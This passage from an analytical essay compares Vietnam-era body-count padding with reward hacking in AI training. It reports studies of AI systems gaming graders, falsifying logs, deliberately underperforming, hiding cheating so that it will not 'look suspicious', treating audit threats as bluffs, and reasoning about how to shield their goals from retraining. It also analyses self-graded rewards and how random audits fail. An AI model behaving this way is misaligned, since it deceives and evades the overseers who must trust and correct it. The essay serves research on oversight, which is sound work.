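In Blanken and Lepore's model, the subordinate sees the state of the world directly, while the principal has to guess. In AI training, by contrast, the designer often built the task and knows the right answer. The designer can also repeat the task as often as necessary, whereas Washington could not fight the same battle again under a different metric. The trade-off between information and incentives arises because a single metric has to serve both purposes. A designer can separate them by training the model on one check and measuring its performance with another that never affects the reward.

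A more serious problem is that Blanken and Lepore fix the subordinate's type before the war begins, and the principal's choice of metric can't change it. Wang and Huang's model likewise covers a single period with no learning. But training is meant to change the AI agent, and it can turn an agent that usually does the task honestly into one that mostly exploits the check.

The change may also spread, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with hackable environments. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise cites evidence from commercial training that reward hacking learned in one environment generalises to broader misalignment. Poor incentives therefore harm a designer more than they harm Blanken and Lepore's principal. They spoil the current work and also make *μ* a less reliable guide, because the designer may still trust the model based on how it behaved before training.

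The military model also assumes that the principal sees the true reading of the metric. Blanken and Lepore mention inflated body counts in a note, but say that self-reporting lies outside their model. Their metric-driven commander kills too many people and reports the number correctly. If he could falsify the reading, even metric 1 would no longer give him perfect incentives, because he could choose the wrong attack and still report a 1.

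The model can include false reports if it treats the report as one of the subordinate's actions. Skalse and colleagues take a similar view of reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, and class it as a special case of reward hacking. But treating reports as actions breaks one of the conditions behind the prediction of excessive optimism, which is that the reading for a given action rises and falls with the true value as the state changes. A commander who reports 250 dead regardless of what happened produces the same reading in every state. The principal may well be even more deceived than before, but Blanken and Lepore's proof no longer shows this.

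Wang and Huang come closer to this problem with a conjecture about AI models that weaken their own evaluation. They suggest that, up to some level of ability, a model does best by putting all its effort into the work, with a bias towards whatever the evaluation measures. Beyond that level, it gains more by also making its output harder to judge, so the designer's results could get worse as the model becomes more capable. They have only a partial proof, and the effect depends on how quickly the evaluation deteriorates. Some of the damage could occur without the AI agent trying to cause it, because longer and more complicated work is harder to check even when the agent reports it honestly.

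## Decide what the absence of a career changes

An officer in Vietnam could pad a body count because he hoped for promotion or feared losing his command. An AI agent has no rank, salary or command. How far this difference weakens the comparison depends on how a metric changes behaviour. A metric can do so in at least three ways, only one of which requires the subordinate to foresee anything.

### Anticipation, selection and reinforcement

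In the familiar case, a subordinate anticipates what will follow from a high or low figure and acts on it. For example, a commander who filed a false report to keep his command was anticipating his superiors' reaction.

Selection can favour a behaviour even when nobody adopts it to get ahead. Suppose 20 of 100 battalion commanders pad their counts, perhaps out of optimism or carelessness. The Army promotes half of them but only a quarter of the other 80. The promoted group contains 10 who pad and 20 who don't, so the share of padders has risen from 20% to 33%. At the same promotion rates, it reaches 50% after a second round and 67% after a third, though no officer has changed his behaviour. Promoted officers also set the demands on those below them, as Ewell could when he left the Ninth Division for a larger command.

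Reinforcement changes the subordinate by making behaviour that came before a reward more likely, whether or not the subordinate wanted the reward or noticed it. An officer who rounds up the figures every evening and never hears a complaint may eventually do it without thinking.

Training on task success certainly uses reinforcement, but it also resembles selection. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a programming task, the update multiplied the share of each kind of successful attempt, much as the Army's promotions multiplied the share of padders. The resemblance is imperfect because all the attempts come from one network, so strengthening one can change the others, while promoting one officer leaves his colleagues as they were. Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they decide which version of a model to keep, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's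 training.

Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures informally. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Whether training also produces anticipation is harder to establish, and the answer may differ from model to model.

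### Six predictions

The table shows how a subordinate's expected behavior differs by route when each route operates alone. "Gaming" means any way of raising the figure without doing the work.

| Situation | Anticipation | Selection | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors threaten to punish gaming | Gaming falls at once if the threat is credible | Little changes until punishment affects who rises | Little changes until penalised attempts enter training |
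| Nobody is scoring the work | Gaming stops | Gaming continues | Gaming continues |
| Gaming can be hidden | Subordinates hide it from whoever might punish them | Those who hide it well outlast those who don't | Hiding develops only if hidden gaming scored better |
| Professional honour opposes gaming | Honour can win, at a cost to the career | Honourable officers rise more slowly | Honest habits can keep gaming from ever starting |
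| Many subordinates do the same job | They differ with their ambitions and fears | They become more alike towards the top | Copies of one model all behave alike |
| Superiors drop the metric | Gaming soon stops | Gaming fades as the people it promoted leave | Gaming lasts until further training removes it |

Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries, so honest habits from earlier training can protect a model much as a professional code of honour protected some officers. The protection is weaker in one respect. If a model tries an exploit once and the check accepts it, the training update makes the exploit more likely, whereas an officer might feel ashamed of his first padded report and never file another.

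Two commanders under the same general could behave quite differently, and an inspector could compare them. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if the model games a certain task in 30% of attempts, every copy does so at about that rate, and there is no honest copy to compare with the others. However, this also means a developer only needs to test one copy.

The last row depends on when the pressure acts. An officer faced it with every report. If the Army had stopped judging commanders by the count in 1969, an officer who padded it only to please his superiors would have had no reason to do so the next day. A deployed model has usually already been shaped by the pressure during training, so repairing a faulty check does not change the models already trained on it.

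The absence of a career therefore changes the remedies more than the risk. Reinforcement can corrupt an AI agent's work even if the agent has no motive, but threats, appeals and a change of metric work only on a subordinate that responds to them. These remedies could still work on AI agents if training has taught the agents to anticipate consequences.

### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training a system to maximise reward does not imply that it will come to want reward, though many people had assumed it would.

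The argument starts from the premise that reward is a number used to update the model, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a system receives reward for eating pizza, training may strengthen computations that recognise pizza and move towards it. The system doesn't need to represent or value the number for this to happen.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the pizza example, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. Because this definition concerns a system's choices, a system could meet it without any internal representation of reward. In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that learn directly from the scores of sampled attempts, such as PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO also learns this way.

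If Turner is right, a high score in training is no evidence that a model has anything like a career motive. This is a good reason to reject the step from "trained on reward" to "wants reward", but a weaker reason to think that no model will ever track its grader, the program or judge that scores its work. Before its training on tasks begins, a language model has been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning. If reasoning about what the grader probably checks helps the model pass, the update will strengthen that reasoning along with everything else that led to the reward. Reinforcement could then produce anticipation of the grader by the mechanism Turner describes.

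### Reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased during o3's training, and described it in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI uses it for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. The researchers examined a stretch of training meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training.

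On tests of whether it would misbehave when tempted, the model became more likely to remark that the test looked like an alignment test, from 2% of attempts to 20.6%. It never made such remarks on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

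The reasoning also depended on incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on. This increase did not occur when they told it that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

In many of the tests that tempted the model, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high. In one, where it could give a safety board a falsified copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated without a significant net change. But successful reward hacking remained very rare across its training tasks, so reasoning about reward grew without frequent hacks to reinforce it. One explanation is that thinking about the grader helped the model do legitimate work that the grader would accept. Similarly, an officer who thinks constantly about the promotion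 board may still file accurate reports, at least until an accurate report would hurt him.

Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint (a version of the model saved near the end of this stretch) with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
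|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |

The improvement on log falsification could mean that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still trying to distinguish the two.

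Metagaming continued after training. OpenAI sampled recent traffic and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. In none of the confirmed cases did the model show awareness that it was in real use. This qualifies the distinction between live and past pressure, because a model can respond to a grader it wrongly believes is present. The rates are very low, but they include only reasoning that the model wrote down and a monitor caught.

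### Threats of audit and review

A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tested how the same model responded to threats. In a trivial task, an instruction called for one kind of number, odd or even, while a stray block of text indicated that the other kind would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either an earlier checkpoint or the released o3. It followed hints labelled "reward", and increasingly "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss". It also decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

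This comes close to Turner's test, since the model had to choose between the reward and the task. The late checkpoint often chose the reward, but not as reliably as Turner's definition requires.

The researchers then told the model that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the instruction. The model followed the hint somewhat less, but still sometimes followed it when detection was almost certain. In another version, they told it a human would review the reasoning behind any response that violated the instruction. Some violations remained, and in several of them the model had reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff, for instance because there would be too much data for anyone to review.

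The late checkpoint took the audit rate into account, which a pure habit would not have done. But it continued even when detection was nearly certain, at which point a careful careerist would have stopped. Its reasoning included doubts about whether anyone would carry out the threatened human review, and these doubts resemble anticipation. Officers in Vietnam had similar grounds for doubt, because no investigation followed the allegations about the Mekong Delta.

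In the comments under the post, one contributor from the research team warned against concluding that the model valued reward for its own sake. It might have wanted reward as a means to something else, and "we can't tell what it is". Another participant replied that a model with a hidden long-term aim was unlikely to give itself away in such an obvious trap. The contributor answered that training had not so far penalised the model for revealing misbehaviour, and that such a small offence was unlikely to lead to retraining that would remove its aims. The same ambiguity exists with officers, since one who wanted a general's star for its own sake could have sent up the same figures as one who wanted it to reform the Army.

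### Changing what a model believes about its grader

What a model writes about its grader may have little to do with how it behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's belief about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, that described what a grader rewards. They used documents because a capable model might disbelieve the same claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on the grader's preference, so the trained models had no example to copy.

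Their early attempts failed for an instructive reason. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted a feature *f* and users wanted its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy produces *f*, the measure is

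R(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − R(users want *f*, grader wants the opposite)

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference. The first features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, so neither choice was better for the task.

The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to have particular loyalties. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. Their explanation has some support, because the model had moved towards users compared with its starting point.

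They also tested two reward hackers that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b (an openly available OpenAI model) and 86 points for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that trick. The breadth evidently depended on the model, since similar training changed gpt-oss-120b far more than Kimi K2.5.

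The researchers made 36 altered copies of each of four checkpoints from o3's capability training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over every other authority grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

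One version of the experiment, about honesty, is more like the body count. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
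|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A fixed habit of finishing the task by any means would have produced similar rates under both beliefs. The late checkpoint also favoured the grader in a second scenario, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator.

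This is the best evidence that training can produce anticipation, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. But it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a model that showed no gap might not have absorbed them. These checkpoints had also received no safety training, which makes them more like recruits whom the Army had judged only by counts than like officers brought up on a code of honour. The 87% therefore does not describe the o3 that people used.

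The late checkpoint largely stopped breaking promises when it came to believe that honesty was to its advantage, without any new rewards for honest behaviour. Under the remedies, a model like that could drop a bad practice faster than the table predicts for reinforcement alone, but its good behaviour would last only as long as it held that belief.

### Models that know someone is watching

A small experiment on newer models suggests that they differ in this respect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task built to tempt them to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

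Reinforcement could explain why Fable 5.2 seemed to behave like an officer expecting an inspection, while Fable 5.1 seemed to follow a fixed habit. If training had often rewarded Fable 5.2 for behaving well on tasks that looked like tests of behaviour, the model could have learned to do so without foreseeing anything. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

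Concealment is better evidence of anticipation when it is aimed at a particular reader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". For much the same reason, some American units carried captured rifles to lay beside unarmed corpses. In a cruder form of concealment, Fable 5.2 sometimes stated that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code. At first peralice mistook these cases for grader errors.

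### Protecting what training might change

A career gives an officer a reason to consider how today's report will affect his future. Two recent cases are closer to this than the case of a model that only optimizes its score on the current task.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would affect later training. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future. It also considered what kind of AI agent it wanted to be. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks mentioned neither training nor future models.

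In their reading, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, so in these examples its reasoning favoured good behaviour. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals intact and pursue them later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement would first have led a model to anticipate the grader, and then to anticipate reinforcement itself.

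*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes the other case, a model that sometimes considered during reinforcement learning how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some examples it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also asked for outputs to be excluded from training or for an attempt to be given a negative reward. An officer who wanted only promotion would be unlikely to ask for a bad efficiency report, so these requests look more like attempts to influence the result of training than attempts to score well.

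Protecting a good goal could also lead a model to give a false answer. Suppose it believes one answer is right but the grader rewards another. It might give the rewarded answer to stay honest in future if it expected training to weaken its honesty whenever an honest answer scored badly. A decent officer could reason similarly and pad one report to keep his command from someone worse. But the model would be risking something other than a career. An officer who loses his command keeps his character and can tell the truth about the count afterwards, as Schwarzkopf did, while a model that scores badly in training may lose the disposition it was trying to protect. The threat of correction could therefore give it a reason to hide.

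## Check whether the AI agent produces its own score

A unit in Vietnam could pad its body count because the Army took the figure from the unit itself. A model in training can similarly inflate its reward only if its own output helps determine that reward, and training methods differ widely in how much they allow this.

### Six sources of reward

This table lists six sources of reward, roughly in order of how much control the model has over them.

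| Source | How the training program computes the reward | How the model could raise it without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside test | Runs tests that the model cannot change | Exploit something the tests miss |
| Another model as judge | Asks a separate model whether the work is good | Write what that judge wrongly accepts |
| Tests the AI agent wrote | Runs the AI agent's own tests on its work | Write tests that check very little |
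| The model's own grading | Asks the model to score its own answer | Give itself a high grade |
| Agreement among its answers | Gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest | Give the same answer every time |
| Its own confidence | Averages how probable the model found the words it wrote | Become more certain, right or wrong |

The last three rewards are self-generated and use no outside facts. Their order is debatable. A model that writes its own grade can raise it in a single attempt, while agreement between attempts rises only if several of them change together. The training program reads confidence from the model's internal probabilities, so the model can't misstate it, but training can still increase it.

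Developers can use an AI agent's own tests without rewarding it for passing them. *CodeLift* (2026), a method for training coding agents, saves the code whenever the agent runs a test, then scores each saved version with fixed outside tests. The agent's tests influence which versions the method scores, but their results never affect the reward. The researchers also cut off network access and removed the project's edit history, where the agent might have found the reference solution.

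An untrained model may rarely exploit a separate judge's flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined 174,760 answers from an untrained model and found only 19 that matched any of 14 known ways to fool a judge. A prediction of which tricks training would reinforce, based on how often the model produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it, scored 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on the judge's errors alone scored 0.937.

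Self-grading can look just as careful. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model being trained judges its own answer against one criterion at a time, without seeing the reasoning behind the answer. The answer's score is the average of the yes-or-no verdicts, so passing four of five criteria earns 0.8. Asking about each criterion separately stops one verdict from influencing the next, but the model still gives every verdict itself.

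### A majority vote for the wrong answer

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. A model attempts it ten times and answers 15 in six attempts and 12 in four. The training program doesn't have the correct answer, so it treats the most common one as correct. The six wrong attempts each get a reward of 1, and the four right ones get 0. The average reward is 0.6, but the accuracy is 0.4.

Each wrong attempt therefore has an advantage of +0.4, and each right attempt −0.6. Under the simplified update from the earlier programming example, the ratio of wrong to right answers grows by a factor of about 2.72 at every step. The last column shows what would happen if the training program rewarded the true answer instead.

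| Step | Measured reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with true answers as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

With more steps, the measured reward approaches 1.0 and the accuracy approaches 0. Disagreement among the answers is the only sign of error in the vote, since a six-to-four split suggests doubt. When all ten answers are wrong in the same way, the result looks the same as it would for a problem the model has mastered.

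*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1 whether or not it is right.

In a real run the votes would vary. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer would win about 17% of votes with ten attempts each, and tie in another 20%. With 64 attempts, it would win only about 4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors due to chance from errors that occur because the model's usual answer is wrong. Larger samples reduce errors due to chance, but they make the vote wrong more often when the model's usual answer is wrong.

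The same procedure helps when the usual answer is right. If six attempts had given 12, accuracy would have risen from 0.6 to 1.0. Now suppose that every problem in a collection splits six to four, and the usual answer is right on a share *m* of them. Accuracy starts at

0.6*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 0.4 + 0.2*m*

and ends at *m*, so training helps if the usual answer is right on more than half the problems. If it is right on 70%, accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.70. If it is right on 40%, accuracy falls from 0.48 to 0.40. The measured reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0 in both cases, so it can't tell a developer which is happening.

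### Early gains

This calculation treats each problem separately, and real training often does better. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes to train models on the questions from several tests without giving them the answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Across the tests analysed, the trained model's average answer was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which should have been the ceiling if each problem were separate.

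The gains depended on what the model already knew. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level of one mathematics test but only 17 on the hardest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a graduate-level science test fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Zuo and colleagues say the method works on hard problems partly because errors are scattered. On the AIME questions, the vote initially chose the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the vote chose a wrong answer, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received 0. In the worked example, by contrast, all ten rewards are wrong. The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always gave 0 would be correct 87% of the time for a model with about 13% accuracy, and would teach it nothing.

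*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each update combines many problems, and at ordinary batch sizes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem itself. Correct votes add up because they push the model in a partly shared direction, while wrong votes on different problems push it in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out.

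They tested this by flipping correct rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random did not change the average direction of the update. When they flipped 20% by a shared rule based on answer length, the update's agreement with the true direction fell to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. At 31% under the same rule, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. Errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern, as when one misconception affects many problems.

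Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's single answers on a mathematics test had risen by 24 percentage points with majority votes and 26 with true answers. The accuracy of its majority vote had risen by 2.5 points with majority votes and 9.8 with true answers. These results come from one model, and Wilson and colleagues caution that agreement at each step does not guarantee that long runs will reach the same result.

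### Collapse in longer runs

Longer runs often end badly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among its own answers to DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on three other tests roughly doubled, reaching 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved. Accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the self-generated reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

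*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples of a small model's final answers contradicting its own work. After 846 steps of majority-vote training, the model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts also gave 0 as the final answer.

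He et al. compared majority voting with four rewards based on confidence, and found that every method improved the model at first and then made it worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The starting model also mattered. On the same problems, a basic Llama model failed by step 40 and a basic Qwen model by step 200, but a Qwen model with further training on worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate.

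The confidence rewards failed in ways that followed from their formulas. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer earns about 0.35 and a 50-token answer about 0.005, so the model learned to write short answers. Two others averaged certainty over the whole answer, so the model could raise its reward by padding the answer with predictable repetition.

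Collapse also depended on how many problems the model trained on. In 600-step runs using majority votes, He and colleagues found that training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They then trained the model on 32 problems for which almost every initial vote was wrong. It settled on wrong answers to those problems, as in the worked example, yet its accuracy on other tests improved.

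*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why training on more problems can make the result worse. Some of a model's settings mainly affect one problem, while others push all answers the same way, such as a general preference for 0. As the number of problems grows, each gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. Every problem adds to the shared preference, so it keeps growing at the same rate. If it grows large enough before the separate answers settle, it overrides them.

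In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three attempts. If *p* is the probability of one answer, the average push towards it is

F = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

A shared preference can grow while *p* lies between about 0.21 and 0.79, which includes the 0.6 of the worked example. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F₀])

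where δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, F* is the largest possible push and F₀ is the push at the start. Halving λ makes the limit about four times as high, and a less confident starting model collapses with fewer problems. When Ding removed the shared preference from a small network, the collapse disappeared, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was much worse at forecasting individual runs of that network, where it did no better than always predicting collapse.

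### Models that grade their own work

Early results from self-grading were encouraging. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, grade them itself and learn from the comparison. After three rounds it outperformed Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on an instruction-following leaderboard, and its grading had also improved. A later method, summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), trained the model's grading as well as its answering, on the argument that a judge that stops improving can lead to reward hacking.

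Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, isolated the effect of rewarding a model for the grade it gives itself. They had small models complete a task and then grade their own work. In one version the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside score. When the grade is the reward, a model can always earn 1 by inflating it, while an honest grade for imperfect work earns less, so inflating the grade maximizes the reward.

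The results were worst for news summaries, where the outside score measured overlap with a reference summary. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's grade reached about 0.95 while its outside score was about 0.05. When the outside score was the reward, that score was about 0.20. The average gap between the grade and the outside score was 0.92 when the grade counted and 0.55 when it didn't, so more than half of the inflation might have occurred without the incentive. On sentiment classification, where the right answer was clearer, the gap was about 0.20.

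A model that grades itself can also get better at convincing judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems. A restricted answer format suppressed the models' reasoning and held accuracy at about 20%. The 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy did not improve. The original, untrained judge also accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, up from 65% before training. Even when three models from different companies all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

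These figures come from conditions that favour the failure. The approval rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 90% of the time can overstate its success by at most 10 points. When the Qwen models could reason normally, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%.

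Self-grading may work better where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested it on puzzles where the solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. Reward accuracy dropped around training step 200 and then recovered, while the model's true score kept rising.

Most experiments so far used short problems with a single answer, but work by AI agents is often harder to judge. In *S3Gym* (2026), where AI agents scored their own moves in games, the scores were less reliable when the outcome depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy. *RLVP* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own actions almost never detected that it had overwritten a file without reading it first, even when it was given the rule. The weakest models may also favour their own work the most. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations and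 found that all of them favoured their own, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the weakest.

### Units that counted their own kills

Africa and Ting's self-graded summaries are the closest match to the body count, because Llama scored the summaries it wrote, just as military units reported the body counts for their own operations. Neither process required anyone else to agree that the work had been done.

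An officer's false report didn't change the Army's standard, and Schwarzkopf could still call his own figures a lie decades later. When a model trains on a reward it generates itself, the same network does the work and judges it, so an update can change its judgment as well as its work. In the worked example, the model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts at the start and in about 3% after three steps. Asking the model to check its work by solving the problem again would then almost always produce the same wrong answer.

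Experiments that freeze the judge show that this change matters more for some rewards than for others. It seems to matter a great deal for majority votes. When Shafayat and colleagues fixed all the votes in advance using the untrained model, training became much more stable without losing accuracy. Freezing the votes may have a drawback, though, since Wilson and colleagues found that the untrained model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the right update. Self-grading can fail even if the judge never changes. *RLVP* found that a frozen judge failed in the same way as a changing one, and traced the failure to the 6% of cases in which the judge wrongly reported a violation. Zhou's unchanged judge was also easier to fool after training.

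The Army's standard for who counted as an enemy arguably changed too. If black pajamas or running away were enough to mark someone as Viet Cong, an officer could report a dead farmer as an enemy without thinking he was lying. The body count may also have changed who made these judgments, if it helped Ewell get his larger command.

This objection is largely right about the rules some troops applied in the field, but much weaker for the Army as a whole. Taylor questioned Hunt's rule and the anonymous sergeant called the killings murder, so the pressure for a high count had not changed everyone's idea of who was an enemy. The low number of captured weapons was also evidence, and no local rule about clothing or running could alter it.

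The two cases therefore differ in degree. A loose rule spread through the Army unevenly, and some people who rejected it could still object. An update to a model reaches every copy that uses the new weights, so the old standard survives only in a saved earlier version or in evidence from outside the model. A little outside evidence can reveal the problem. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers. They could tell from the model's accuracy on those problems when to stop training, close to its peak performance on the other tests.

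## Work out how many false reports get through at machine speed

A 1% check like the one Shafayat and colleagues used can show that something is wrong, but when AI agents report on thousands of tasks, people will also act on the unchecked 99%. The number of false reports that get through depends on how often the agents fail, how often they misreport a failure, and how many reports someone checks in time.

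### Ten thousand tasks

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI agents attempt 10,000 tasks and report every success. They also report a fifth of their failures as successes, which is within the 15% to 53% range from the tests described earlier.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Failures reported as successes | 400 | 1,400 |
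| All success reports | 8,400 | 4,400 |
| False share of success reports | 4.8% | 32% |
| True success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 84% | 44% |

A success report on the harder tasks is almost seven times as likely to be false as one on the easier tasks. The reported success rate also falls by only 40 percentage points when the true rate falls by 50, because some of the extra failures are reported as successes.

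The reported rate still correctly shows which tasks went worse, but only because the agents misreport the same share of failures on both sets of tasks. If they misreported half their failures on the harder tasks, the reported rate there would be 65%. If they misreported 77% of them, it would be 84% again and would show no decline.

False reports matter more when one piece of work builds on another. If a project relies on ten success reports, and false reports occur independently, the chance that at least one is false is 39% for the easier tasks and 98% for the harder ones.

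### What an audit can find

Suppose an auditor picks success reports at random and always recognises a false one. If a share *q* of the reports is false, the chance of finding at least one among *n* reports is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The auditor needs to read 62 reports on the easier tasks, or eight on the harder ones, to have a 95% chance of encountering a false one. At ten minutes a report, reading 62 takes a little over ten hours, while reading all 8,400 would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks for one person.

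Finding one false report doesn't show how common they are. To estimate the 4.8% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor has to read about 440 reports, which takes 73 hours. An auditor who misses half of the false reports has to read more to catch even one, about 125 for a 95% chance, and will estimate the false share at half its real value.

Random auditing therefore shows with little work whether a batch of reports is trustworthy, but it removes very few of the false ones. The 62 audited reports contain three of the 400 false ones on average, which leaves 397 for other people to act on. Even those three do harm if someone issues the refund or releases the software before the auditor gets to them.

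### Copies that make the same mistakes

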